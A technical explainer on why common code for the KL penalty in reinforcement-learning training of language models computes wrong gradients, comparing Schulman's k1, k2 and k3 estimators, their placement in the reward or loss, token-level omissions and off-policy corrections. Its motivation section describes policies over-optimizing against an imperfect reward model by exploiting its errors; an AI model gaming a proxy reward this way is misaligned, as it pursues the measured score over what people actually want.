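# Errors in the gradient of the KL penalty when training language models by reinforcement learning

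## The KL penalty and three ways to estimate it

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for drifting away from a frozen reference model. In June 2025 Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos, in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that much open-source code differentiates a sampled estimate of this penalty, which in general does not give the penalty's gradient. They also found code that handles each token separately and leaves out part of the gradient. The paper gives Munos's affiliation as Meta FAIR and says Tang's part was done while at Meta GenAI. It covers whether code implements the penalty correctly, not whether the penalty is worth using.

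### What the penalty is for

In reinforcement learning the language model is called a policy, written π. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y, and a reward r(y) scores the response. The reward may come from a reward model (a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer) or from a program that checks, say, the answer to a mathematics problem. Training adjusts the parameters of π to raise

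E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E is the average over responses y sampled from the policy π, π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise.

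The best policy under this objective is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). A large β keeps it near the reference, and a small β concentrates it on the responses with the highest reward. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Nathan Lambert shows that maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from π to this best policy. The penalty therefore determines which policy training should end at, as well as slowing training down.

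The penalty is usually added to limit over-optimization. A reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgment, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimized language models against the proxies. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point increased, the score from the 6-billion-parameter model first rose and then fell. More preference data delays the decline, but the delay grows slowly with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller,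 the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons.

That is good evidence for monitoring the divergence, but weaker evidence for adding an explicit penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, the penalized policy scored no better with the stand-in judge than an unpenalized one. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

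The penalty is also meant to prevent loss of diversity. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who applied it to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, note that it also acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many responses. This is because the KL formula contains the average of log π(y), which is the negative of the policy's entropy. In their style tasks, human judges rated only the style of a continuation, so they also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

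### Two directions, and the need for samples

KL divergence is not symmetric. The intended penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's samples. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over the reference policy's samples. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" KL, contrary to the usual naming.

A case with only two possible answers, A and B, makes the difference concrete. Let the reference policy give each a probability of 0.5. If the policy collapses entirely onto A, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.693 (logarithms here are natural). The forward KL is infinite, because the policy never produces an answer that the reference policy gives half the time. Reverse KL puts a finite price on abandoning an answer; forward KL does not. Now take a milder policy, one that gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2:

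π = (0.8, 0.2), π_ref = (0.5, 0.5).

The reverse KL is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.193, and the forward KL is 0.223.

With two answers the sum takes one line, but with real responses it has too many terms to compute. Ziegler and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and their style tasks called for continuations of 24 tokens, which makes about 10¹¹³ possible responses. The log-probability of any single response is easy to compute, however, because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training code therefore samples some responses from π, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages over the samples.

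### Gradients from samples

Estimating the gradient takes more care than estimating the value, because the parameters of π also determine which responses turn up in the sample. Policy gradient methods deal with this as follows. For any score R(y) that does not itself depend on the parameters,

∇E[R(y)] = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)],

where the second step uses ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). The vector ∇log π(y) is the score function (the name has nothing to do with reward). It is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable, and R(y) sets how far to move along it.

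Averaged over the policy's own samples, the score function is zero:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability one response gains must come from the others, and the score function averages to zero under the policy. In the two-answer case, let the policy have a single parameter, the log-odds of A against B. The score function is then 0.2 on A and −0.8 on B, and its average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Subtracting a baseline such as the average reward from R(y) can therefore reduce noise without changing the expected gradient, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

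Programmers rarely code such gradients by hand. They write a loss, a number for the optimizer to reduce, and automatic differentiation software such as PyTorch applies the chain rule to the operations that produced it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that the software cannot differentiate sampling. It treats the sampled response as a fixed string of tokens, so the gradient it computes leaves out how the sample depends on the parameters.

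There is a standard way around this for the reward. The programmer writes the loss −R(y) log π(y) and marks R(y) with a stop-gradient, which means it is treated as a constant when differentiating. The derivative is −R(y) ∇log π(y), which is the policy gradient with its sign flipped for minimization. The value of this loss means very little, because training uses only its derivative.

### Schulman's three estimates

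The estimates in common use come from a blog post, John Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). The page carries the date 7 March 2020, though Tang and Munos cite it as 2017. Schulman, a co-author of the over-optimization study, considers how to estimate a KL divergence from samples when the probability of each sample is available but the full sum is not. For a response y sampled from π, the three candidates are

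k1 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

k2 = ½ [log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]²,

k3 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1.

Tang and Munos call them the vanilla, squared and variance-reduced estimates. In the two-answer case they take these values:

| | π | π_ref | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average over π | | | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
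| Standard deviation | | | 0.555 | 0.124 | 0.195 |

k1 is the definition of reverse KL with the average taken off, so it is unbiased: its average is exactly the true value, 0.193. It is also noisy. A divergence is never negative, yet k1 is negative on every response that the policy produces less often than the reference policy does.

k2 is never negative and varies much less, at the cost of some bias, here about 11 percent too low. Schulman explains why the bias is small when the two distributions are close. The average of k2 is itself a kind of divergence, and it agrees with KL up to second order in the distance between them.

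k3 starts from k1 and adds a control variate, a quantity with an average of zero that tends to be high when k1 is low. The added quantity is π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1. Its average over the policy's samples is Σ π_ref(y) − 1 = 0, so k3 is as unbiased as k1. In the example the addition is −0.375 on A and +1.5 on B, which pulls the two values of k1 towards each other. Any multiple λ of the control variate would also leave the average alone. The λ with the least variance is hard to compute, and Schulman settles on λ = 1 because log x is never greater than x − 1, which guarantees that k3 is never negative.

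Schulman's formula for k3 requires the ratio π_ref/π. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the formula but defines the ratio as π/π_ref. With that ratio, k3 averages 0.167 on the two answers and is no longer an unbiased estimate of the KL penalty.

Schulman compares the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions with unit variance. When the means are 0.1 apart, the true KL is 0.005, and the standard deviation is 20 times that value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the means are 1 apart, the true KL is 0.5, and k2 and k3 have a smaller advantage. The standard deviation is then 2 times the true KL for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 has a bias of 25 percent. He concludes that k3 appears strictly better than k2. Tang and Munos repeated the comparison on distributions over 100 options and also found k3 more accurate than k1.

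k3 usually has lower variance than k1, but not always. It contains the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y), which becomes very large when the policy almost never produces a response that is still likely under the reference policy. If the policy in the example shifts to (0.99, 0.01), k3 on answer B is about 45, and its standard deviation is roughly ten times that of k1.

All of this concerns k1, k2 and k3 as measurements of the KL. The post mentions that KL is often used in reinforcement learning as a diagnostic to monitor during training. It does not discuss putting an estimate into a loss and differentiating it, and an estimator that measures the KL well can still work badly as a loss.

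### In the reward or in the loss

An implementation can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the code treats the estimate as a constant, using a stop-gradient, and subtracts β times it from the reward. In the loss, the code adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates it along with the other terms. In Lambert's sample code, the first is `rewards - self.beta * per_token_kl` and the second is `pg_loss_max + self.beta * per_token_kl`.

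The older practice is k1 in reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained on r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using the algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). With β = 0.1 in the two-answer case, the penalty lowers the reward for a sampled A by 0.047 and raises the reward for a sampled B by 0.092. The policy gradient then uses the adjusted reward as it would any other.

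*DeepSeekMath* (2024) changed both how the KL penalty is estimated and where it is applied. PPO trains a value network, often about as large as the policy, to predict rewards as a baseline. The paper's new algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has no value network. It samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in the paper's own training run), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the advantage, the number that multiplies the score function. A penalty inside the reward would also be normalized, so the paper puts the penalty in the loss to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantage. It also replaces k1 with k3, citing Schulman, and describes k3 as unbiased and guaranteed to be positive. This is true of k3's value, except that k3 is zero when the two probabilities are equal, but the optimizer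 uses only k3's derivative.

GRPO became very popular for training reasoning models, which spread the use of its loss. Tang and Munos say that the problem might affect TRL, the Hugging Face library for reinforcement learning of language models, and Open Instruct, the training code of the Allen Institute for AI. They find the same design in the pseudocode for GRPO, citing both the DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 papers, and in later work that borrowed it. Their examples are a critical study of R1-style training by Zichen Liu and colleagues and d1, a method by Siyan Zhao and colleagues for teaching diffusion language models to reason. They also cite the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues as an example of a penalty in the loss, but that paper's formula puts the penalty in the reward, so the criticism of differentiated estimates does not apply to it.

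## What gradient each estimate produces

The policy's parameters affect the KL penalty in two ways. They set how often the policy produces each response, and they also appear inside the estimate, which contains π(y). Write K(y) for any of the three estimates, and treat a whole response as a single choice. The product rule then gives

∇E[K] = ∇ Σ π(y) K(y) = Σ π(y) ∇K(y) + Σ K(y) ∇π(y) = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π].

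E[∇K] is the path-wise part of the gradient, which measures how the estimate changes on fixed samples. E[K ∇log π] is the score-function part, the change from producing different samples. Tang and Munos point out that code that differentiates K in the loss computes only the path-wise part, because the software holds the samples fixed. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that when K is in the reward, the stop-gradient sets ∇K to zero and the policy gradient supplies only the score-function part.

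### The correct gradient

Let x = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The reference policy is frozen, so ∇x = ∇log π. Since k1 is x itself, its path-wise part is the average of the score function, which is zero. The score-function part is then the whole gradient:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[x ∇log π].

This is why the older practice, k1 in reward, is sound. For the same reason, any other implementation can be checked quickly by comparing the coefficient that multiplies ∇log π with x. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this check throughout. The coefficient is the estimate itself if the estimate is in the reward, and the estimate's derivative with respect to x if it is in the loss.

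| | Formula | Coefficient in reward | Coefficient in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | x | x | 1 |
| k2 | x²/2 | x²/2 | x |
| k3 | x + e⁻ˣ − 1 | x + e⁻ˣ − 1 | 1 − e⁻ˣ |

Two entries equal x: k1 in reward and k2 in loss.

The two-answer case gives numerical values for the other entries. The policy is (0.8, 0.2), and the score function is 0.2 on A and −0.8 on B. The correct estimate gives 0.470 × 0.2 = 0.094 when the sample is A and −0.916 × −0.8 = 0.733 when it is B. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average 0.222. Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive value lowers the log-odds of A and moves the policy back towards the reference.

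| | Sample A | Sample B | Average | What the average is the gradient of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | reverse KL |
| k2 in loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | reverse KL |
| k1 in loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 | a constant |
| k3 in loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 | forward KL |
| k3 in reward | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 | reverse KL minus forward KL |
| k2 in reward | 0.022 | −0.336 | −0.050 | average of k2 minus reverse KL |

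### k1 and k2 in the loss

With k1 in the loss, the coefficient of ∇log π is 1 for every response. The term's gradient does not depend on the reference policy, so it cannot pull the policy towards it, even though k1 is an unbiased estimate of the KL. Adding β times k1 to the loss has the same effect on the update as subtracting the constant β from every reward. The expected update does not change, but each sample contributes an extra β ∇log π, which is usually just noise.

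k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, yet it gives the correct gradient in the loss. Two errors cancel here. The full gradient of k2's average is 0.172 in the example, which is wrong for the KL. Differentiating k2 on fixed samples omits the score-function part, −0.050, and leaves 0.222. The cancellation is exact for any pair of policies, because the derivative of x²/2 is x. Apart from added constants and multiples of k1, whose gradients average to zero, k2 is the only function of x with this property.

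### k3 in the loss and in the reward

k3 is k1 plus the control variate π_ref/π − 1. The control variate averages to zero for every policy, so its full gradient is also zero. Its two parts are not zero, however. The path-wise part is

E[∇(π_ref/π)] = −E[(π_ref/π) ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π),

the gradient of the forward KL, and the score-function part is the same vector with the opposite sign. An implementation that computes both parts loses nothing by the addition. One that computes a single part is left with a forward-KL gradient that nothing cancels.

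In the loss, the gradient of k1 averages zero and the gradient of the control variate averages ∇KL(π_ref‖π), so the whole regularizing effect comes from a term that Schulman added to reduce variance. Tang and Munos show this by multiplying the control variate by a number λ. The KL estimate is unbiased for any λ, but its gradient in the loss averages λ ∇KL(π_ref‖π). In the example, that is 0 for λ = 0, 0.300 for λ = 1 and 0.600 for λ = 2. Tuning λ to reduce noise in the KL estimate would also change the strength of the penalty.

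When k3 is in the reward, its k1 term contributes the correct gradient and its control variate subtracts the forward-KL gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* derives this difference, which is 0.222 − 0.300 = −0.078 in the example. Because the difference is negative, the "penalty" raises the log-odds of A and drives the policy further from the reference. k3 is never negative, so it lowers the reward of every response, but it lowers B's reward (by 0.584β) more than A's (by 0.095β). The policy already produces B too rarely, and the policy gradient then makes B even less likely. With equal reference probabilities, the penalty has this effect at every policy except the reference. k2 in the reward has the same defect.

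Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, as *A Comedy of Estimators* notes. Here the two terms sum to 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. This works on-policy for any unbiased estimate, but not for k2, which is biased and would give 0.172.

### When the policy has moved far from the reference

k3 in loss gives nearly the correct gradient when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy makes a response 5 percent more likely than the reference does, the correct coefficient is 0.0488 and k3's is 0.0476. Liu and colleagues describe k3 in loss as a first-order approximation of the correct penalty and show how it fails when the policy is further from the reference. For a response that the policy makes 100 times more likely, the correct coefficient is 4.6, while k3's can never exceed 1. For a response it makes 100 times less likely, the correct coefficient is −4.6 and k3's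 is −99.

The variance of k3's coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence, Σ π_ref(y)²/π(y) − 1, which grows very fast as the policy's probability for an answer that is likely under the reference policy approaches zero. In the two-answer case, it rises from 0.56 when the policy is (0.8, 0.2) to 24 when the policy is (0.99, 0.01). The variance of the correct coefficient falls from 0.31 to 0.21 over the same range.

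At (0.99, 0.01), a single draw of B contributes 48.5 to the gradient of k3 in loss, compared with 3.9 for the correct estimate. A draw of A contributes less than 0.01 to either. With four samples per batch, 96 percent of batches contain no B, and in those k3 in loss gives a gradient of about 0.005, one hundredth of its average of 0.49. A batch with one B gives about 12. The policy therefore drifts with almost no penalty in most batches and occasionally receives a very large correction.

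The correct estimate also relies on rare draws here. Its standard deviation is 8.5 times its average, against 9.8 times for k3. But its average is only 0.045, so k3's standard deviation is more than twelve times as large in absolute terms. Absolute noise is what matters when β is fixed and the KL gradient is added to the reward gradient. Liu and colleagues call k3 the weaker regularizer. That is true for responses the policy overproduces and for most small batches, but in this example k3's average gradient is larger than the correct one at both policies.

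### A different optimum

Forward and reverse KL are both smallest when the policy equals the reference. Without a reward, then, k3 in loss still leads to the right place. With a reward it does not. Instead of heading for the intended optimum, proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), training climbs E[r(y)] − β KL(π_ref‖π). Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) equal to a common constant c, which keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives

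r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = c, or π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)).

Tang and Munos give this formula and find c by binary search. With only two answers, c can be found by solving a quadratic equation. Suppose A and B have equal reference probabilities, the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and β = 0.1. Then c² − 1.1c + 0.05 = 0, so c = 1.0525, and the probability of B is 0.05/1.0525, about 4.8 percent. At the intended optimum, the probability of B is 1/(1 + e¹⁰), about 0.005 percent, which is roughly a thousandth as much.

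The two optima also respond differently to β. Halving β to 0.05 cuts B's share to 2.4 percent under k3 in loss and to about two in a billion under the intended objective. A value of β tuned with one penalty therefore cannot simply be reused with the other. If B is a wrong answer, the extra probability that k3 in loss leaves on it lowers the expected reward. If B is a legitimate alternative that the reward fails to credit, keeping it may be welcome, but it is not what a programmer who wrote a reverse-KL penalty intended.

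### Tests on a 100-option problem

Tang and Munos checked these results on a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the policy makes one choice from a fixed set of options. They used 100 options, few enough to compute the exact gradient for comparison. They drew the reference policy's logits (the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities) from a normal distribution with unit variance, and added a second such draw to get the starting policy's logits. They used 4 samples per gradient by default, and 16 or 64 in some comparisons. The learning rate was 1, and they repeated each experiment 100 times.

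The first test measured the error of each gradient estimate as the number of samples grew. The error of the correct estimate kept falling, while the errors of k1 in loss and k3 in loss levelled off because their averages converge to the wrong vector.

Next they dropped the reward and tried to bring the policy closer to a target using each gradient alone. The correct estimate reduced the reverse KL, and k3 in loss reduced it more slowly. With k1 in loss the KL went up, probably because updates that are pure noise make the parameters wander.

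In the last test, Tang and Munos added random rewards, started the policy at the reference, and tracked its divergence from the intended optimum. With the correct estimate, the divergence fell to a floor that was lower with more samples. Neither k1 in loss nor k3 in loss brought the policy closer to that optimum than where it started. For k3 in loss, they also measured the distance to the forward-KL optimum, which shrank steadily as the sample size increased. This is strong evidence that k3 in loss optimizes a different objective, rather than optimizing the intended one badly. The size of the gap depends on the rewards and on β, so it is specific to this problem.

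*A Comedy of Estimators* reports a similar check on short binary sequences, where the probability of each digit depends on how many ones came before it. This model has two parameters, and its gradient can be computed exactly. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward had consistently low gradient bias. k3 had high bias and high variance in both the reward and the loss.

### Correct implementations

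For samples from the current policy, three implementations give the coefficient x: k1 in reward, k2 in loss (`0.5 * (logp - ref_logp)**2`), and a loss term with a stop-gradient on the log-ratio (`(logp - ref_logp).detach() * logp`). Tang and Munos describe the last form as common in practice. Its value is not an estimate of the KL, so a programmer who wants to monitor the divergence should compute k1 or k3 separately.

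k2 in loss and the stop-gradient form agree on every sample as well as on average. Both suit GRPO, because they correct the gradient and still keep the penalty out of the advantage calculation.

Subtracting a baseline from x may reduce the noise. Tang and Munos suggest the KL itself as a near-optimal baseline. Because the KL is unknown, they approximate it with a leave-one-out average, which for sample i is the mean of x over the other samples in the batch. Leaving out sample i keeps the estimate unbiased. Including it would multiply the expected gradient by (n − 1)/n for n samples. On the bandit, the leave-one-out baseline reduced the variance only marginally. A baseline can also increase the noise. In the two-answer case, subtracting the true KL of 0.193 raises the standard deviation of a one-sample gradient from 0.26 to 0.33.

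Liu and colleagues suggest a loss associated with the language model MiniMax-01 for cases where stability matters most. The loss's coefficient, π(y) − π_ref(y), always lies between −1 and 1. Its gradient is that of half the squared difference between the two distributions. This is a different penalty with its own optimum, so using it does not correct the gradient of the KL penalty.

### Who showed that k2 in loss is correct

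In October 2025, Liu and colleagues described the equivalence of k2 in loss and k1 in reward as "first proven in our work". They do not cite Tang and Munos, who had published the essential step almost four months earlier, on 11 June 2025. Tang and Munos showed that differentiating k2 gives x ∇log π, whose average is the gradient of the reverse KL. They also noted that the stop-gradient form yields the same estimate.

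Informal work may have made the same claim before June. A blog post by Liu, Liu and colleagues makes it, but the post is undated and its abstract matches that of the October paper, so it does not establish an earlier date. The post links to a previous online discussion and to a code change in OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, and either might predate June. The use of k2 in the loss, as opposed to the proof, seems to predate Tang and Munos's paper. According to Liu and colleagues, it was the penalty in ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning released in May 2025.

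### Bug or design choice

The other dispute concerns what to call k3 in loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat the direction of the KL, its normalization and the choice of estimate as options in a design space. They identify k3 with the unnormalized KL, a version of the divergence for quantities that need not sum to one:

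Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + Σ (π_ref(y) − π(y)).

The average of k3 over the policy's samples equals this expression. Tang and Munos cite the work as concurrent and reply that they regard such implementations "as a *bug* rather than a design".

The identity is correct, but it does not justify differentiating k3 on fixed samples. A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so the second sum and its gradient are both zero. The exact gradient of the unnormalized KL from π to π_ref is therefore the ordinary reverse-KL gradient, with coefficient x, as Zhang and colleagues themselves derive. k3 in loss instead produces the forward-KL gradient, which is the gradient of the unnormalized KL from π_ref to π. A developer who wants a forward-KL penalty can deliberately choose k3 in loss, at least on-policy. But GRPO's published objective uses the reverse KL, so k3 in loss is better described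 as a bug for that objective.

Zhang and colleagues use different terms but also find that GRPO's penalty has the wrong gradient, because it lacks an importance ratio, the factor that corrects for samples drawn from an older policy. Multiplying k3 by that ratio before differentiating adds the missing score-function part. This holds even on-policy, because the ratio equals 1 there but its derivative is ∇log π.

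## Later tokens and older samples

The derivations so far treat a whole response as one choice. Training code usually estimates the KL at each token, adds up the estimates and differentiates the sum. The result is only part of the gradient, even if the estimate at each token is a sound one such as k2 in loss. This is the second error that Tang and Munos describe.

### What the token-level gradient leaves out

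Let y_t be token t of a response. Let x_t be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for that token given the tokens before it (its prefix), and let g_t be the token's score function. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the log-ratio of the whole response is Σ x_t and its score function is Σ g_t. The divergence adds up as well:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t KL_t],

where KL_t compares the two models' next-token distributions after the prefix, and E averages over responses sampled from the policy. The policy affects this quantity through its next-token distribution at each prefix, and also through how often each prefix occurs.

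For a single choice, the correct gradient was E[x ∇log π]. Substituting the two sums gives

∇KL = E[(Σ_s x_s)(Σ_t g_t)],

which contains a product x_s g_t for every pair of tokens. The products with s earlier than t average to zero. Once the prefix of token t is fixed, x_s is a fixed number, and g_t averages to zero over the possible next tokens. This makes sense, since a token cannot change the divergence of the tokens before it. The remaining products are

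∇KL = E[Σ_t x_t g_t] + E[Σ_t g_t Σ_{s>t} x_s].

The first term is the token-level gradient. The second term is the effect of each token on the divergence at later tokens. Token-level code omits this effect because the code holds the sampled prefixes fixed.

A two-token response shows the difference. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5 under both the policy and the reference policy. After A, the two models give the second token the same probabilities. After B, the second token is C or D, and the policy gives them probabilities (0.9, 0.1) where the reference policy gives (0.5, 0.5), a KL of 0.368. The parameter for the first choice is the log-odds of B against A, so the score function is 0.5 on B and −0.5 on A.

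| Response | Probability | x_1 | x_2 | Token-level gradient, first choice | Sequence-level gradient, first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then either token | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.588 | 0 | 0.294 |
| B, then D | 0.05 | 0 | −1.609 | 0 | −0.805 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.184 | 0 | 0.092 |

The policy can reduce its divergence by correcting the second choice or by choosing B less often. The token-level gradient only corrects the second choice, while the sequence-level gradient also makes the policy less likely to choose B.

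The omission can also change the policy that training ends with. With β = 0.1, suppose the reward is 0 for any response that starts with A, 0.059 for B then C, and −0.161 for B then D. The example policy is then the intended optimum, because B earns 0.037 more than A on average and the penalty for the later divergence is the same size (0.1 × 0.368). The token-level gradient leaves that penalty out of the first token's update, so training raises the probability of B until the penalty on the first token's own divergence offsets the extra reward. This happens at 59 percent instead of 50.

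### Token-level k3

With k3 in the loss at every token, each token contributes the gradient of a forward KL between next-token distributions. The total is still not the gradient of the sequence-level forward KL, because GRPO samples the prefixes from the policy instead of the reference policy. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that when a sequence-level divergence is split into tokens, the prefixes must come from the first distribution in the divergence, which for forward KL is the reference policy.

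If the reference policy chooses B half the time and the policy chooses it one time in ten, token-level k3 gives the divergence after B a fifth of the weight that forward KL would. The total gradient also isn't the token-level part of the reverse-KL gradient, because its direction at each token is wrong. Tang and Munos conclude that it is not even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. k3 in loss is exactly equivalent to forward KL for a single choice, but for a language model the equivalence holds only one token at a time.

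### Three corrected estimates

Tang and Munos give three estimates of the full gradient, all with the correct average:

| Estimate | Formula for one response |
|---|---|
| Whole-sequence | (Σ_s x_s)(Σ_t g_t) |
| Leave-one-out | (Σ_s x_s − v)(Σ_t g_t), where v is the mean of Σ x_s over the other responses in the batch |
| Cumulative | Σ_t (Σ_{s≥t} x_s) g_t |

The whole-sequence estimate is generally the noisiest because it multiplies every token's score function by the log-ratio of the entire response. Subtracting v from that log-ratio usually reduces the noise by centring it. In the two-token example, subtracting the true KL of 0.184 lowers the standard deviation of the first-choice gradient from 0.251 to 0.233.

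The cumulative estimate drops the products that average to zero, which make up almost half of all the products. If every token adds independent noise of the same size to the log-ratio, the average variance of the multipliers also falls by about half. Tang and Munos note that this estimate is hard to improve further because a useful baseline for each token is difficult to compute.

The older practice, k1 in reward, includes the missing part as long as the algorithm credits each token with the rewards that follow it. GRPO complicates this because it normalizes rewards within each group. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for pass-or-fail rewards, the normalization changes the objective from the pass rate p to 2 arcsin √p. Including a penalty in the reward changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which distorts this objective. The paper's method,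 FRPO, computes the advantage from the original rewards and then subtracts the cumulative estimate, β Σ_{s≥t} x_s, at each token. This takes about ten extra lines of code.

### Exact sums over the vocabulary

A model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so code can compute KL_t exactly at each sampled prefix instead of estimating it from one token. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that the sum of these values is an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level KL, with variance no higher than that of k1.

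Differentiating the sum still gives only the token-level gradient. In the example, the exact KL is 0 at the first token and, if that token was B, 0.368 at the second. Averaged over samples, the sum is 0.184, which is correct. But 0.368 depends only on the second token's probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the first token's probabilities is zero. Those probabilities affect how often B is sampled, but the software does not differentiate through the sampling.

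Exact KL values are useful once the missing part of the gradient is added back explicitly. Multiplying the first token's score function by the exact later KL gives 0.184 when the sample is B and 0 when it is A. The average is again 0.092, and the standard deviation falls from 0.251 to 0.092. Amini and colleagues derive a gradient estimator from the same principle. They report more stable training and a better trade-off between reward and KL on a task that steers GPT-2 towards positive film reviews.

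### The case for the token-level gradient

Zhang and Ba (2026) do not regard the omission as a fault. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, they derive the same two gradients and recommend the token-level one for reasoning models. They object that the sequence-level gradient penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so an early token's multiplier can be a sum of thousands of log-ratios, most of which may have little to do with that token. They argue that this added penalty does not help if the reward is reliable.

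Unrelated log-ratios do not bias the gradient, but they add variance that grows with sequence length. A model can train better on a biased gradient with little noise than on an unbiased one with a lot of noise.

The evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 5.9 percent before training to 31.2 percent with GRPO, which uses a token-level penalty, but to only 10.6 percent with WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty.

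This gap cannot be attributed to the missing part of the gradient alone. WARP is a separate training method built around averaging model weights, and its reference policy is a moving average of the policy rather than a frozen model. The moving reference is unlikely to explain the gap, since GRPO with a similar reference and a token-level penalty reached 34.8 percent. However, WARP also subtracts a reverse-KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO differentiates k3 in the loss. WARP's penalty sums log-ratios over the response, while Zhang and Ba average their token-level penalty over tokens, so the same β produces penalties of very different strength. A clean test would keep the algorithm and the estimate fixed, add only the later-token term and retune β.

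Yao and colleagues come closer to such a test, because both of their methods build on GRPO. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, on six benchmarks. With the 30-billion-parameter model, FRPO scored higher than GRPO with a KL penalty in the loss on all six, by 10.8 points on average. FRPO scored higher on four benchmarks with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and on two with the 4-billion-parameter model. With the latter, it scored almost 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. Putting the penalty in the reward before normalization made training collapse at all three sizes.

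FRPO changes more than the later-token term, since its penalty also passes through the importance ratio and clipping that GRPO applies to the advantage. FRPO's results are still evidence against a general rule that sequence-level penalties fail on long reasoning. The distillation test by Tang and Munos is also evidence against it, because sequence-level estimates reduced the KL faster than token-level ones. The token-level gradient is not the gradient of the KL-penalized objective, though it may be a good regularizer in some settings.

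### Samples from an older policy

Everything above assumes that the samples come from the current policy. In practice, a trainer generates a large batch of responses, splits it up and makes several updates, so after the first update the samples come from an older policy, π_old. The software that generates text may also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

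Weighting each sample by the importance ratio w = π(y)/π_old(y) converts an average over π_old into an average over π. Yifan Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO applies this ratio to the advantage but not to the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues find the same omission generally in code that puts the KL penalty in the loss. Putting the penalty in the reward avoids this error, because the penalty then becomes part of the advantage, which PPO multiplies by the ratio.

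In the earlier case with two answers, suppose the samples come from (0.5, 0.5) and the policy has since moved to (0.8, 0.2), a larger shift than one batch would normally cause. Without the ratio, the gradient from k2 in loss averages 0.414 instead of the correct 0.222, and the gradient from k3 in loss averages 0.638. With k1 in loss, the average changes from zero to −0.3, which pushes the policy further towards A.

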